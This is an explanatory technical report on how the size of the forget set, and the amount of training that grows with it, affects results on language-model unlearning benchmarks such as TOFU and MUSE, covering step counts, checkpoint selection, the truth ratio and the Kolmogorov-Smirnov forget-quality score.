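# Forget-set size in language model unlearning benchmarks

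## What unlearning benchmarks test and why the amount to forget matters

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. For a language model, that data may be one person's biography or a whole series of novels. An unlearning benchmark is a standard test of how well unlearning works. It consists of a model, some training data to remove from it, and measurements to take afterwards.

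Two such benchmarks recur in this report. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can forget some of 200 invented authors while retaining the rest. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, from news articles and the Harry Potter books, and checks six properties, including how well a method works as the amount to forget grows. Both benchmarks vary that amount because a method that does little harm when removing a small amount can ruin the model when removing more.

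### Why a model may have to forget

Some of the pressure for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lets people ask an organisation to delete personal data about them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reported in February 2026 that this is one of the most frequently exercised rights in the regulation. Most such requests presumably concern ordinary databases, where deletion is routine. Deletion is harder in a language model because whatever it has kept about a person is spread across its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody yet has a general way to find the ones that hold a given fact.

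However, France's regulator, CNIL, applies the right to a model's weights as well as its training files when the model is not anonymous. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model, and the company may in principle refuse because retraining the model would cost too much. In the second, a model built for insurers includes details of a person's insurance settlement in its answers, and the company must in principle find a remedy.

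Copyright is the other source of pressure. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge training on protected works, but courts have begun to ask whether the model itself contains a copy. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copied song lyrics. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and US courts have not yet addressed the question. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract from the model. If they are right, developers have a reason to make particular works hard to extract, however the training suits are decided.

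### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means deleting the data to be forgotten and retraining the model from scratch on what remains. It is the one sure way to make a model behave as if it had never seen that data. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen et al., 2026), a survey of erasure rights in machine learning, describes full retraining as the route that most authorities and scholars consider closest to what the GDPR requires. Some legal scholars hold that Article 17 supports a person's demand for full retraining, but CNIL, the French data protection authority, lets a company object on grounds of cost.

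Maini and colleagues estimate that the data and computing behind a large model cost millions of dollars, which no company will spend on each deletion request. Time is also short, since the GDPR normally allows one month to respond, with two more for complicated cases.

Approximate unlearning instead starts from the finished model and trains it a little further, with an objective chosen to weaken the influence of the unwanted data. This takes far less time than retraining. By Lee and colleagues' timings, the simplest method could make one pass through 800,000 tokens of news (tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) in under a minute on eight graphics processors.

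The company gives up the guarantee that the data is gone. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that approximate methods may leave traces of the data and that there is no standard way to check. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten under standard tests, but the results changed when the researchers reworded the questions and used cleverer prompts.

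Three families of approximate methods matter for the question of size:

- Gradient ascent (GA) runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted data, so that the correct answers become less likely.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes those answers less likely, but its push on an example fades once the model has unlearned it.
- Representation methods work on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads. Representation misdirection (RMU), for instance, steers the activations on unwanted data towards a random direction.

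Developers often combine such a method with a retain loss, an extra training term that rewards correct predictions on data the model should keep.

### A single author as an example

GPT-4 invented the 200 authors in TOFU and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, working from a short list of attributes that included a birthplace, an award and the parents' professions. One of the authors is Carmen Montenegro, and one question about her is what genre she mostly writes in (historical fiction). Maini and colleagues trained existing language models on all 4,000 question-answer pairs until the models could answer most of the questions.

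Suppose a developer wants to make the model forget Montenegro. Her 20 pairs are the forget set, the training examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The pairs about the other 199 authors are the retain set, whose content the model should keep. The standard of success is the retrained model, a reference model trained on the retain set but not the forget set. TOFU calls it the retain model.

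That standard requires more than withholding the true answer. A retrained model asked about Montenegro's genre will guess. It may say romance, and it has no special reason to favour or avoid historical fiction. An unlearned model that gives the true answer an extremely low probability therefore also fails to meet the standard, because it avoids that answer more than a retrained model would.

Full retraining takes too much compute, but TOFU can still use a retrained model because the fictitious authors enter the model only in a short final stage of training, known as finetuning, on those few thousand pairs. Repeating that stage without the forget set takes very little compute. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them earlier, so the experimenter knows exactly where the knowledge came from. This design means that TOFU tests the removal of recently acquired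 facts. Removing something that a model absorbed in its main training, from an unknown number of web pages, may well be a different problem, and Maini and colleagues list this among the limits of their design.

Prediction loss, or cross-entropy loss, measures how well a language model predicts an answer. The model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If each token of the answer about historical fiction gets a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If each gets 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. Ordinary training lowers it, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set.

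A batch is the group of examples that the model processes together, which in TOFU is 32 question-answer pairs. The training program uses the average loss on a batch to calculate a small change to the weights, called an update step. An epoch is one pass through the whole forget set, even when the method also trains on retained examples.

Montenegro's 20 pairs fit into one batch, so an epoch on them is one step. Twenty authors have 400 pairs, and an epoch takes 12 or 13 steps. Maini and colleagues trained for five epochs whatever the size of the forget set, which meant about ten times as many weight updates for 20 authors as for 2. They wanted the work to grow in proportion to the forget set, so that removing one person would take little compute. But the larger task then differs from the smaller one in both the amount to forget and the amount of training.

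### Why the amount matters

Real-world requests differ in size by several orders of magnitude. TOFU imitates the case of a private person with a single Wikipedia article. The Harry Potter books in MUSE come to 1.1 million tokens. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) describes forget sets built from requests that cover 50 works at a time. Regulators can require even more to be erased. In an opinion on AI models, EDPB (2024) lists erasing part of a training set among the possible remedies for unlawful processing and, where that is not possible, erasing the whole set or the model. The opinion also names the volume of personal data as one factor a regulator may weigh when deciding what is proportionate.

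The first TOFU results suggest that it is unsafe for a developer to test a method on a small request and trust the result for a large one. None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tested did much damage to the rest of the model when removing 2 authors, but all four damaged it severely when removing 10 or 20.

Some of the resulting models could no longer write coherent sentences. After only two epochs of unlearning, one was asked about the career plans of another invented author, Raven Marais. It began a plausible sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running". This happened even though the unlearning method, a form of gradient ascent, included a term to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to its old ones.

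The methods failed on 2 authors as well as on 20. On the 2-author task they did little harm, but they failed the forgetting test because the unlearned models were still easy to distinguish from the retrained one in a statistical comparison. Some of the models that had unlearned more authors came close to the retrained model on that comparison, but by then they were unusable.

Later work on TOFU has found the same pattern. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that difficulty rises steadily across models and methods as the forget set grows from 1% to 10% of the authors, so it uses the 10% task for its main analysis. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger forget sets bring broader losses, both in performance on the retained authors and in general usefulness. Graßhoff and colleagues found reports in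 the wider unlearning literature that performance can deteriorate exponentially as more data is removed. They add that the law is unsettled on how far such damage would excuse a company from complying.

The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its cause is less clear. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* also tracks the effect of longer unlearning. Between the first epoch and the fifth, the score on retained authors fell from about 90% to 66%, while the score on real-world facts fell only from 82% to 80%. More training therefore does damage by itself, mostly close to the forgotten material. When a larger forget set also brings more update steps, a drop in the model's abilities could come from either.

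### One large request or many small ones

A company may have to remove a great deal of data because it receives one very large request or because it receives small ones month after month. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish a method's scalability, which is how its score changes as the forget set grows, from its sustainability, which is how its score changes as the number of successive requests grows. They illustrate sustainability with Alice, who asks for the removal of her data, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. If the company has 30 days to act on each request, it must finish removing Alice's data before Bob asks, so it must remove Bob's data from a model that unlearning has already altered once.

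The same data can be used to test both single and sequential unlearning. Lee and colleagues removed 3.3 million tokens of news from a model in one operation, then ran a second experiment in which they split the same tokens into four parts and removed them one after another. The model lost abilities in both experiments, but the second mixes the effect of the amount removed with the effect of repeated intervention. This report uses forget-set size to mean the amount removed in a single operation.

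Small requests can also be combined into a larger forget set. CNIL accepts that a company may retrain periodically and handle several requests at once, within the legal time limits. If a company handled approximate unlearning the same way, a few weeks of small requests would become one forget set.

A comparison at each forget-set size must measure both whether forgetting still succeeds and how much else the model loses. TOFU measures forgetting with its forget quality score and what the model retains with its model utility score. Neither score is of much use alone, because a model that can only repeat one word will never reveal what Carmen Montenegro writes, while a method that changes nothing will preserve every ability the model had. Lee and colleagues plotted only what the model had kept against forget-set size, so their curves don't show whether forgetting still succeeded at each size.

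## Choosing the sizes and the training budget

Researchers measure the size of a forget set as a share of the training data or as a number of people, facts, or tokens. These measures can rank the same tasks differently, so a result at 10% on one benchmark is weak evidence about results at 10% on another.

TOFU sets the size of its forget sets as a share of its invented authors. Its largest standard task, forget10, covers 10% of them, or 400 question-answer pairs. That is 10% of a short finetuning stage, but almost nothing compared with the trillions of tokens in a large model's main training. A share also depends on how much retained text the experimenter includes. In MUSE's book task, the Harry Potter novels make up about 60% of the finetuning text, because the fan-wiki pages in the retain set are shorter than the novels. *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a paper on robust unlearning, forgets 5%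 of a question set about 200 celebrities and trains with a retain set only twice as large as the forget set. In TOFU's 5% task, forget05, the retain set is 19 times as large.

Counting people is closer to how privacy requests arrive. In TOFU, the number of people rises with the number of facts because every author has exactly 20 question-answer pairs. A forget set of 40 pairs therefore covers two authors. It could instead contain one pair about each of 40 authors, and the model would then have to forget one fact about each person and keep the other 19. Maini and colleagues call this instance-level unlearning and leave it to future work. Without it, their benchmark can't show whether a larger forget set is harder to unlearn because it covers more people or because it contains more facts.

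Token counts let us compare a biography with a novel, and they track the amount of computation, but they are a poor guide to how many separate facts the text contains. They are also easy to misread. Lee and colleagues list TOFU's forget set at 0.15 million tokens. If that covered only the 400 pairs of forget10, each pair would average 375 tokens, far too many for a question and an answer of a sentence or two. The figure fits all 4,000 pairs much better, at 37 or 38 tokens each. In that case forget10 has about 15,000 tokens, and the smaller MUSE news task is more than fifty times as large. A size comparison is easiest to use when it includes all three measures.

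### The three TOFU splits

TOFU has three standard forget sets. The step counts below assume batches of 32 pairs.

| Task | Authors to forget | Pairs to forget | Pairs to retain | Steps in 5 epochs | Steps in 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forget01 | 2 | 40 | 3,960 | about 6 | about 12 |
| forget05 | 10 | 200 | 3,800 | about 31 | about 62 |
| forget10 | 20 | 400 | 3,600 | about 63 | 125 |

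The retain set shrinks as the forget set grows, so each task needs its own retrained model. On TOFU the shrinkage matters little. Maini and colleagues compared their three retrained models on forget-set questions and found no statistically detectable difference (p-values from 0.77 to 0.99). The questions that check retained knowledge can also stay the same, because TOFU reserves 400 pairs that never enter any forget set (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Negative Preference Optimization*). The shrinkage becomes serious only in much larger tasks, such as those Zhang and colleagues built to forget up to 90% of the data.

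The forget sets may also be nested, meaning that the 2 authors in forget01 are among the 10 in forget05, and those 10 are among the 20 in forget10. Nesting would let an experimenter follow the same 2 authors through all three tasks and see whether they become harder to forget when more authors must be forgotten with them. Without nesting, forget05 could be harder than forget01 just because it contains harder authors. Maini and colleagues ran one of their checks on the questions common to all three sets, so the sets do overlap, but that doesn't prove they are nested. An experimenter who relies on nesting should first compare the question lists in the released data.

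Even with nested sets, forget01 is a single choice of 2 authors out of 200. Zhang and colleagues average their results over five random seeds, which accounts for randomness in training but not in the choice of authors. Drawing several forget sets of each size would account for both. Each new draw requires its own retrained model, but on TOFU that takes only about 600 finetuning steps.

### More to forget also means more training

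Each step count in the table is the number of batches per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs. Forty pairs make 1.25 batches, 200 make 6.25 and 400 make 12.5. At five epochs, the 40-pair task therefore gets 6 weight updates and the 400-pair task gets 63.

At forget01, even the figure of 6 steps is uncertain, because 40 pairs fill one batch and leave 8 over. Over five epochs, a program that drops the leftover pairs takes 5 steps, and one that trains on them as a smaller batch takes 10. Two experiments with identical published settings can therefore differ by a factor of two in their number of steps. At forget10, the same choice only changes the total from 60 to 65.

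The number of steps matters so much because all these experiments use AdamW as the optimiser, the rule that turns a batch's gradients into weight changes. AdamW rescales the gradients, so the size of each change depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the scale of the loss. Zhang and colleagues note this property when they vary the weights of their loss terms. At a fixed learning rate, ten times as many steps let the model's weights move up to about ten times as far.

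This growth follows from TOFU's rule that the work of unlearning should be proportional to the forget set's size. Training for a fixed number of epochs satisfies this rule automatically. Maini and colleagues concede that the rule is "perhaps not optimal".

There is good reason for that doubt. Sixty-three steps on 2 authors would take no more compute than the standard forget10 run, which is trivial next to retraining, so the rule saves very little compute on small requests and leaves them with hardly any training. Maini and colleagues tried ten epochs on forget01 with a small model, Phi-1.5, and forgetting still fell short. But those ten epochs are only about 12 steps, fewer than half of what forget05 gets in five epochs, so we can't tell from this trial what forget01 would look like with as much training as the larger tasks.

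Later papers have kept the three splits and changed the budget. *TULIP* (2026), which adjusts a different layer of the model for each input, trains for 10 epochs with batches of 16. This gives 25, 125 and 250 steps for the three tasks, four times the original numbers, so its forget10 results and TOFU's come from different amounts of training.

*Cascade* (2026), another method paper, reports results on all three splits and attributes the differences between them to the scope of removal, because the data construction, metrics and evaluation stay fixed. That inference also requires the amount of training to stay fixed.

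### Fixed epochs, fixed steps or matched forgetting

With a fixed number of epochs, the model trains on every pair the same number of times, whatever the size of the forget set. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) follows TOFU in this, with 5 epochs and batches of 32. The design suits a developer who has one training recipe and wants to know how it will perform on a larger unlearning request, but it leaves the cause of any extra damage unclear.

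Fixing the number of steps removes that ambiguity but introduces another. If every run gets 63 steps, the model processes about 2,000 forget pairs per run, or about 50 passes over each pair at forget01, 10 at forget05 and 5 at forget10. The weights can move equally far in all three runs, but the model trains on each fact only a tenth as often at forget10 as at forget01. A large forget set may then look harmless only because the model has not yet forgotten it.

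The choice between epochs and steps often seems to be a matter of habit. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* counts epochs on TOFU but caps training at 100 steps on WMDP, a benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. *TULIP* trains for one epoch on WMDP and describes this as the default.

Matched forgetting means training at each size until some measure of forgetting reaches a chosen level, and only then comparing what the model has kept. The stopping rule in *Erase or Hide?* would work for this. The paper pairs TOFU questions with randomly chosen wrong answers and scores those answers by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the answer being scored. The wrong answers average 0.1971, and unlearning stops when the model's answers fall to that score. The paper applies the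 rule only to forget01, but the rule doesn't depend on that size.

This design comes closest to measuring what most people want to know, which is how much ability a model must give up to forget more. The result is only as good as the measure that defines "forgotten". Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a common software framework for unlearning benchmarks, warn that TOFU's long answers share sentence patterns, so ROUGE can reflect the pattern rather than the fact. An average can also hide that the model has completely forgotten half of the authors and kept the other half. Some methods may never reach the chosen level at some sizes, so the experimenter has to set a maximum number of steps and report the failures along with the successes.

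Four runs would largely separate the effect of forget-set size from that of the amount of training: 2 authors for 6 steps, 2 authors for 63 steps, 20 authors for 6 steps and 20 authors for 63 steps. The standard TOFU comparison includes only the first and last. If 63 steps do as much harm with 2 authors as with 20, the amount of training explains the damage. If they do much less harm with 2 authors, the larger forget set is itself more damaging.

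The batch can also grow with the forget set. With batches of 4, 20 and 40 pairs, all three tasks take 10 steps per epoch, so five epochs give each task 50 steps and five passes over every pair. Computation still grows linearly, as TOFU's rule requires. Updates are noisier for the smaller sets, since an average over 4 pairs varies more than one over 40. That may matter for unstable methods, but it is probably a smaller difference than a tenfold gap in steps.

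### Learning rate, warm-up and retained examples

Maini and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.00001 for all three tasks. They also tried lower rates and found that a tenth of that value barely changed the weights. Using one rate for all sizes simplifies the comparison, but the rate may suit some sizes better than others.

TOFU also raises the learning rate gradually over the first epoch. This practice, called warm-up, keeps the early steps small while the optimiser's running averages settle. One epoch is 12 or 13 steps at forget10 but only one or two at forget01, so the smallest task has almost no warm-up. If the rate starts at zero, the first step doesn't change the model, which wastes one of 63 steps at forget10 and one of 6 at forget01.

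Stating warm-up in steps avoids this mismatch, but the number of steps has to fit within the shortest run. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) mentions a warm-up of 20 steps on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. On forget01, 20 steps would be longer than the entire five-epoch run. *TULIP* uses no warm-up.

After the first epoch, Zhang and colleagues lower the learning rate steadily until the end of the tenth. A rate that rises and falls linearly averages half its peak however long the run is, so this schedule doesn't change the tenfold gap between forget01 and forget10. But it makes runs of different lengths harder to compare at the same step, because the rate is still substantial at step 60 of a 125-step run and almost zero at step 60 of a 62-step run. Lee and colleagues keep the rate constant, which makes checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) easier to compare across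 runs of different lengths.

In methods with a retain loss, the amount of retained data used in training also grows with the forget set. TOFU draws one retained pair at random for each forget pair, to keep the total work linear in the size of the forget set. Five epochs therefore use 200 retained pairs at forget01, 1,000 at forget05 and 2,000 at forget10, which is at most 5%, 26% and 56% of the retain set. Every step has the same mix, but training covers far more of the retain set in the larger tasks. This favours large forget sets and may offset some of the harm from the extra steps. Plain gradient ascent lacks this benefit because it has no retain loss.

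*Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses the same one-to-one ratio in a different kind of method. It derives one set of weight changes from five epochs of finetuning on the forget set and another from five epochs on an equally large sample of retained questions. At forget01, that sample is 40 of 3,960 questions, which is a small sample for estimating what the model should keep. At forget10, it is 400 of 3,600.

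An experimenter can draw more retained pairs for each forget pair, or give the retain loss more weight. Zhang and colleagues found that the retain loss matters more as the forgotten share grows, and they raised its weight for their largest tasks. Using the same weight at every size shows how a fixed recipe scales, while tuning it for each size shows how well the method can perform.

### Which checkpoint to report

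A training run produces many checkpoints, and a table usually has room for one. Maini and colleagues plot the model after each of five epochs, and the most natural one to report from their set-up is the last. If a method gets worse the longer it runs, reporting the last epoch penalises large forget sets, which by then have had ten times as many updates as small ones. The bias can also go the other way. On Llama-2-7B, two of their methods with a retain loss first lost much of the model's ability, then slowly regained it while forgetting got worse. A run of 6 steps may end during the drop, while one of 63 steps may have time to recover.

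Zhang and colleagues train for ten epochs and compare methods at the epoch where each reaches its highest forget quality. This limits how much overtraining lowers the scores on large forget sets, since a run that peaks early and then collapses is scored at its peak. But this works only if an evaluation falls during the peak. In the curves that track each run, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the model after every step on forget01 and only after every epoch on the two larger tasks. Gradient ascent on forget01 peaked at the sixth step and then declined sharply. On forget10 the evaluations are 12 or 13 steps apart, so they could miss a peak that lasts only a few steps. Gradient ascent may therefore look worse on the larger tasks than it was at its best.

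The rule also favours the runs that fluctuate most, because it keeps the best of about ten readings. *Revisiting the Past* describes forget quality as highly sensitive, which makes the highest reading an unreliable basis for choosing a model. The rule further relies on information that a developer would not have in practice. Zhang and colleagues themselves observe that the right moment to stop gradient ascent varies from case to case with no clear pattern.

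Lee and colleagues stop at the first epoch where the model scores lower on the retain set than the retrained model, or at the tenth epoch if that never happens. Because they check only once per epoch, the model can lose much of its ability before the rule stops training. With plain gradient ascent and plain NPO, training stopped after one epoch on both news and books, and the model's retain-set score had already fallen to zero.

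The number of steps between checks grows with the forget set. Each step in MUSE covers 65,536 tokens, so an epoch takes about 12 steps on the smallest news task and about 50 on the largest. If Lee and colleagues used the same rule in their size experiment, a method that collapses early ran about four times as long on the largest task as on the smallest before its first check. Checking every 10 steps would remove this difference.

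Checking the retain-set score more often would expose another difficulty. If every run stopped just as its score fell below the line, the scores would be nearly equal at all sizes. The effect of size would then appear in how much the model had forgotten by that point, which Lee and colleagues' size curves leave out. Part of the decline in those curves could come from longer epochs overshooting the line by a larger margin.

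The position of the line also matters. In the news task, the original model scores 55.2 on the retain set and the retrained model 55.0, so a method can lose only 0.2 points before it reaches the line. In the book task, the original model scores 66.9 and the retrained one 74.5, so the model is below the line before unlearning begins. Read literally, the rule should then end every run after one epoch unless unlearning raises the score. Lee and colleagues nonetheless list the fourth and fifth epochs for two of their methods on books, which is hard to reconcile with that rule. Each forget-set size has its own retrained model and therefore its own line, so a comparison of sizes should report the line for each.

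Dorna and colleagues object to any selection rule that needs a retrained model, because a developer who had one would not need to unlearn. Their objection applies both to selecting by peak forget quality and to MUSE's rule. They instead select using measures of memorisation and general ability, and consider it legitimate to tune on the forget set, since the aim is to erase that particular data.

In their own results, gradient difference, which is gradient ascent plus a retain loss, ranks first of eight methods on memorisation and ability alone, but last once the score includes privacy tests that compare the model with a retrained one. Selection without a retrained model therefore tends to favour excessive forgetting, and longer runs allow more of it. It seems reasonable for a benchmark to choose checkpoints without the retrained model and then evaluate them against it.

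### Tuning each split separately

Some recent papers choose new settings for each forget-set size. *TULIP* tunes separately for every benchmark, model and split. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) lists the settings it selected for older methods at 5% and 10% of TOFU, and they differ a great deal:

- Gradient ascent has a learning rate of 0.000001 at 5% and a tenth of that at 10%, with ten epochs in both cases.
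- Gradient difference has 20 epochs at 5% and 10 epochs at 10%. At 5% the weight on the forgetting loss is zero, and at 10% it is 0.2.
- WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, has a learning rate ten times lower at 10% than at 5%, half as many epochs and a retain-loss weight of 0.1 where the smaller task has 3.0.

With equal batches, gradient ascent at 10% takes twice as many steps as at 5%, each a tenth as large, so the weights can move only about a fifth as far. The chosen rate is also the lowest in the search range and a tenth of one that Maini and colleagues had found too small to have much effect. It may have preserved the model only because it caused so little unlearning. Gradient difference at 5% has a forgetting weight of zero, so it is just further training on retained data. A table that lists these runs under one method's name compares different procedures as well as different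 sizes.

Tuning a method separately for each forget-set size is a fair test of its best performance. Using a single configuration for every size can be unfair, because a value that works on 40 question-answer pairs may not work well on 400. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* keeps TOFU's recommended settings for the older methods and studies one parameter of its own method on forget01, which has 40 pairs.

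*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports results with a default configuration and with tuning for each split. Its method, GUARD-IT, redirects a model's activations while the model is answering and never updates the weights, so the number of training steps does not affect the results. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the default configuration has an average score of 0.58 on both forget01 and forget05, which suggests that size makes no difference between 1% and 5%. Tuning raises the average to 0.64 on forget01 and 0.59 on forget05, a gap of 0.05. On models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, tuning changed the average by no more than 0.02.

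If an experimenter does tune by size, every size should get the same number of trials. Dorna and colleagues allow 27 trials per method, so three sizes would need 81. They put the turnaround for an experiment on their smallest TOFU model, with 1 billion parameters, at 15 minutes. At that pace, tuning one method at all three sizes would take about 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Also running the default settings at each size would add less than an hour.

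## Measuring forgetting and utility at different sizes

Comparing results across forget-set sizes requires scores that mean the same thing at every size. TOFU's model utility comes close, because it uses the same kind of questions whether the model must forget 2 authors or 20. Forget quality is harder to compare because it is the p-value of a statistical test between the unlearned model and the retrained one, and for the same difference between the models, the p-value shrinks as the number of questions grows. A model with the same flaw at every size can therefore pass on forget01 and fail on forget10.

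### The truth ratio

Both scores use the truth ratio, which compares how likely a model finds false answers with how likely it finds the true one. TOFU's training answer to the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of it ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and five false answers in the same format, one of which names romance instead. The truth ratio for the question is

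$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here q is the question, ã is the paraphrased true answer, the five â are the false answers, and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. The formula uses the paraphrase because finetuning on the exact wording of the original answer may inflate that answer's probability.

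Suppose a model trained on Montenegro gives the tokens of the true paraphrase a typical probability of 0.50 and those of the false answers an average of 0.28, for a truth ratio of 0.56. A retrained model might give 0.40 and 0.36, for a ratio of 0.90. These probabilities are invented, but the ratios are realistic. *Nullify* (2026), which steers a model's activations instead of retraining it, reports that ratios on forget05 and forget10 peak at 0.56 to 0.58 before unlearning, while the retrained models' ratios centre on 0.90 and 0.91.

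The ratio can also go too high. If unlearning lowers the true answer to 0.04 and leaves the false ones at 0.36, the ratio is 9, ten times the retrained model's.

Maini and colleagues preferred this ratio to the probability of the true answer because two models retrained with different random seeds can give that answer different probabilities, even though neither was trained on it.

### From truth ratios to forget quality

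TOFU compares the whole spread of truth ratios, since two models can have the same average and still treat individual questions very differently. It uses the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which works as follows:

1. Compute the truth ratio of every forget-set question under the unlearned model and again under the retrained model. This gives two lists of numbers.
2. For any value x, find the share of each list that is at or below x.
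3. Find the x at which the two shares differ most. That difference is D, the test's measure of the gap between the models.
4. Convert D and the lengths of the lists into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution.

If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios lie below 0.8 but only 55% of the retrained model's do, the gap at 0.8 is 0.15. If the gap is smaller at every other ratio, D is 0.15.

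TOFU uses the p-value as its measure of forget quality. A high p-value is the desired result, whereas most research looks for a low one as evidence of a difference. Zhang and colleagues treat any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. But a test can fail to find a difference either because the models are alike or because it had too few questions to detect one.

Maini and colleagues compared their three retrained models and found high p-values on both forget-set questions (0.77 to 0.99) and retained ones (0.85 to 0.97), which showed that the test does not produce false positives from small differences. Two of the forget-set p-values, 0.7659 and 0.9900, are exactly what the test gives for gaps of 0.15 and 0.10 on 40 questions. Both come from comparisons with the forget01 model, which suggests that all 40 of forget01's questions also belong to the two larger forget sets.

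### Model utility

Model utility combines three measurements on each of three sets of questions. The sets are the retained invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. The measurements are:

- the probability of the correct answer, which for the real authors and world facts is its share among several choices
- ROUGE-L recall, the overlap between the model's own answer and the correct one
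- one minus the truth ratio, with negative values set to zero

Each measurement detects something the others miss. A model can assign a high probability to the right answer and still write a bad one, which lowers only ROUGE. It can also write a wrong answer while the right one is still almost as probable as before.

The utility score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, or nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If all nine are 0.7, utility is 0.7. If one falls to 0.01, the sum of reciprocals rises from about 13 to 111 and utility drops to 0.08, while the ordinary average would still be 0.62. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that one very bad number would lower the score sharply even if the other eight were good.

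Using a harmonic mean makes it hard to interpret a curve of the score against forget-set size. A fall from 0.7 to 0.08 can mean that the model has lost all nine measured abilities or only one. In one of TOFU's runs on forget05, performance on retained authors dropped sharply while world knowledge barely changed, a difference that can't be seen in the combined score. An experimenter comparing sizes should publish all nine numbers as well as their harmonic mean.

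### How the number of questions changes forget quality

TOFU's appendix gives the rule for rejecting the hypothesis that two lists, of lengths n and m, come from the same distribution. At significance level α, the test rejects it when

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

The p-value is the smallest α at which the rule still rejects. With two lists of equal length n, solving for α gives

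$$p \approx 2\,e^{-nD^2}$$

*Temper-Then-Tilt* states the same approximation. The number of questions, n, is in the exponent, so for a fixed gap the p-value shrinks exponentially as n grows. The table below is calculated from this formula and is not a published result.

| Questions | Forget quality when D = 0.15 | Smallest D that fails at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (forget01) | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 200 (forget05) | 0.022 | 0.14 |
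| 300 (forget10, capped) | 0.0023 | 0.11 |
| 400 (forget10, all) | 0.00025 | 0.10 |

A gap of 0.15 passes easily at forget01 but fails at both larger sizes. To pass at forget10, a model must match the retrained one about three times as closely as at forget01. The formula is slightly off for short lists (for 40 questions it gives 0.81, while the exact value is 0.77), but this error is much smaller than the effect of n.

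The table has two rows for forget10 because implementations differ. Zhang and colleagues score at most 300 of the task's 400 question-answer pairs, chosen at random, and say they follow TOFU in this. TOFU's published forget10 p-values match an exact test on 300 questions. Newer work seems to use all 400. Dorna and colleagues describe forget10 as 400 examples in their tests of metrics, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), a paper on unlearning only the most informative tokens, reports a forget10 score for an untouched model that fits 400. According to the table, scoring 400 questions instead of 300 can by itself lower forget quality about tenfold, so old and new forget10 scores are not directly comparable.

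The effect is easy to find in published results. The next table lists p-values from the works named, with the gap behind each one in brackets, calculated by solving the exact test backwards. An "untouched" model has trained on all 200 authors and has not yet unlearned anything. The refusal control, from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, leaves the model unchanged and adds an instruction to refuse any question that resembles the material to be forgotten. GUARD-IT is that paper's own method.

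| Model compared with the retrained one | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, never trained on TOFU | 0.165 (0.25) | 0.030 (0.15) | 0.003 (0.15) | Maini and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, untouched | 5 × 10⁻⁴ (0.45) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ (0.41) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ (0.38) | Maini and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B, untouched | 1 × 10⁻³ (0.43) | 7 × 10⁻¹³ (0.38) | 2 × 10⁻²¹ (0.35) | *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* |
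| Llama-3.2-1B, refusal control | 3 × 10⁻³ (0.40) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ (0.39) | – | *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GUARD-IT | 0.77 (0.15) | 0.0014 (0.19) | – | *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* |

The refusal control is the clearest case, because its gap is nearly the same at both sizes but its forget quality falls by more than ten orders of magnitude.

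The model in the first row never trained on TOFU, so it can't remember the invented authors. Maini and colleagues list a high p-value for such a model among the results that a sound test should give, but it passes only at forget01, where its gap is the largest of the three. Some gap is expected, because a retrained model has learned from the other authors how TOFU's answers are usually written and this one hasn't. A failing score at forget10 is therefore not by itself evidence that a model still remembers any of the invented authors.

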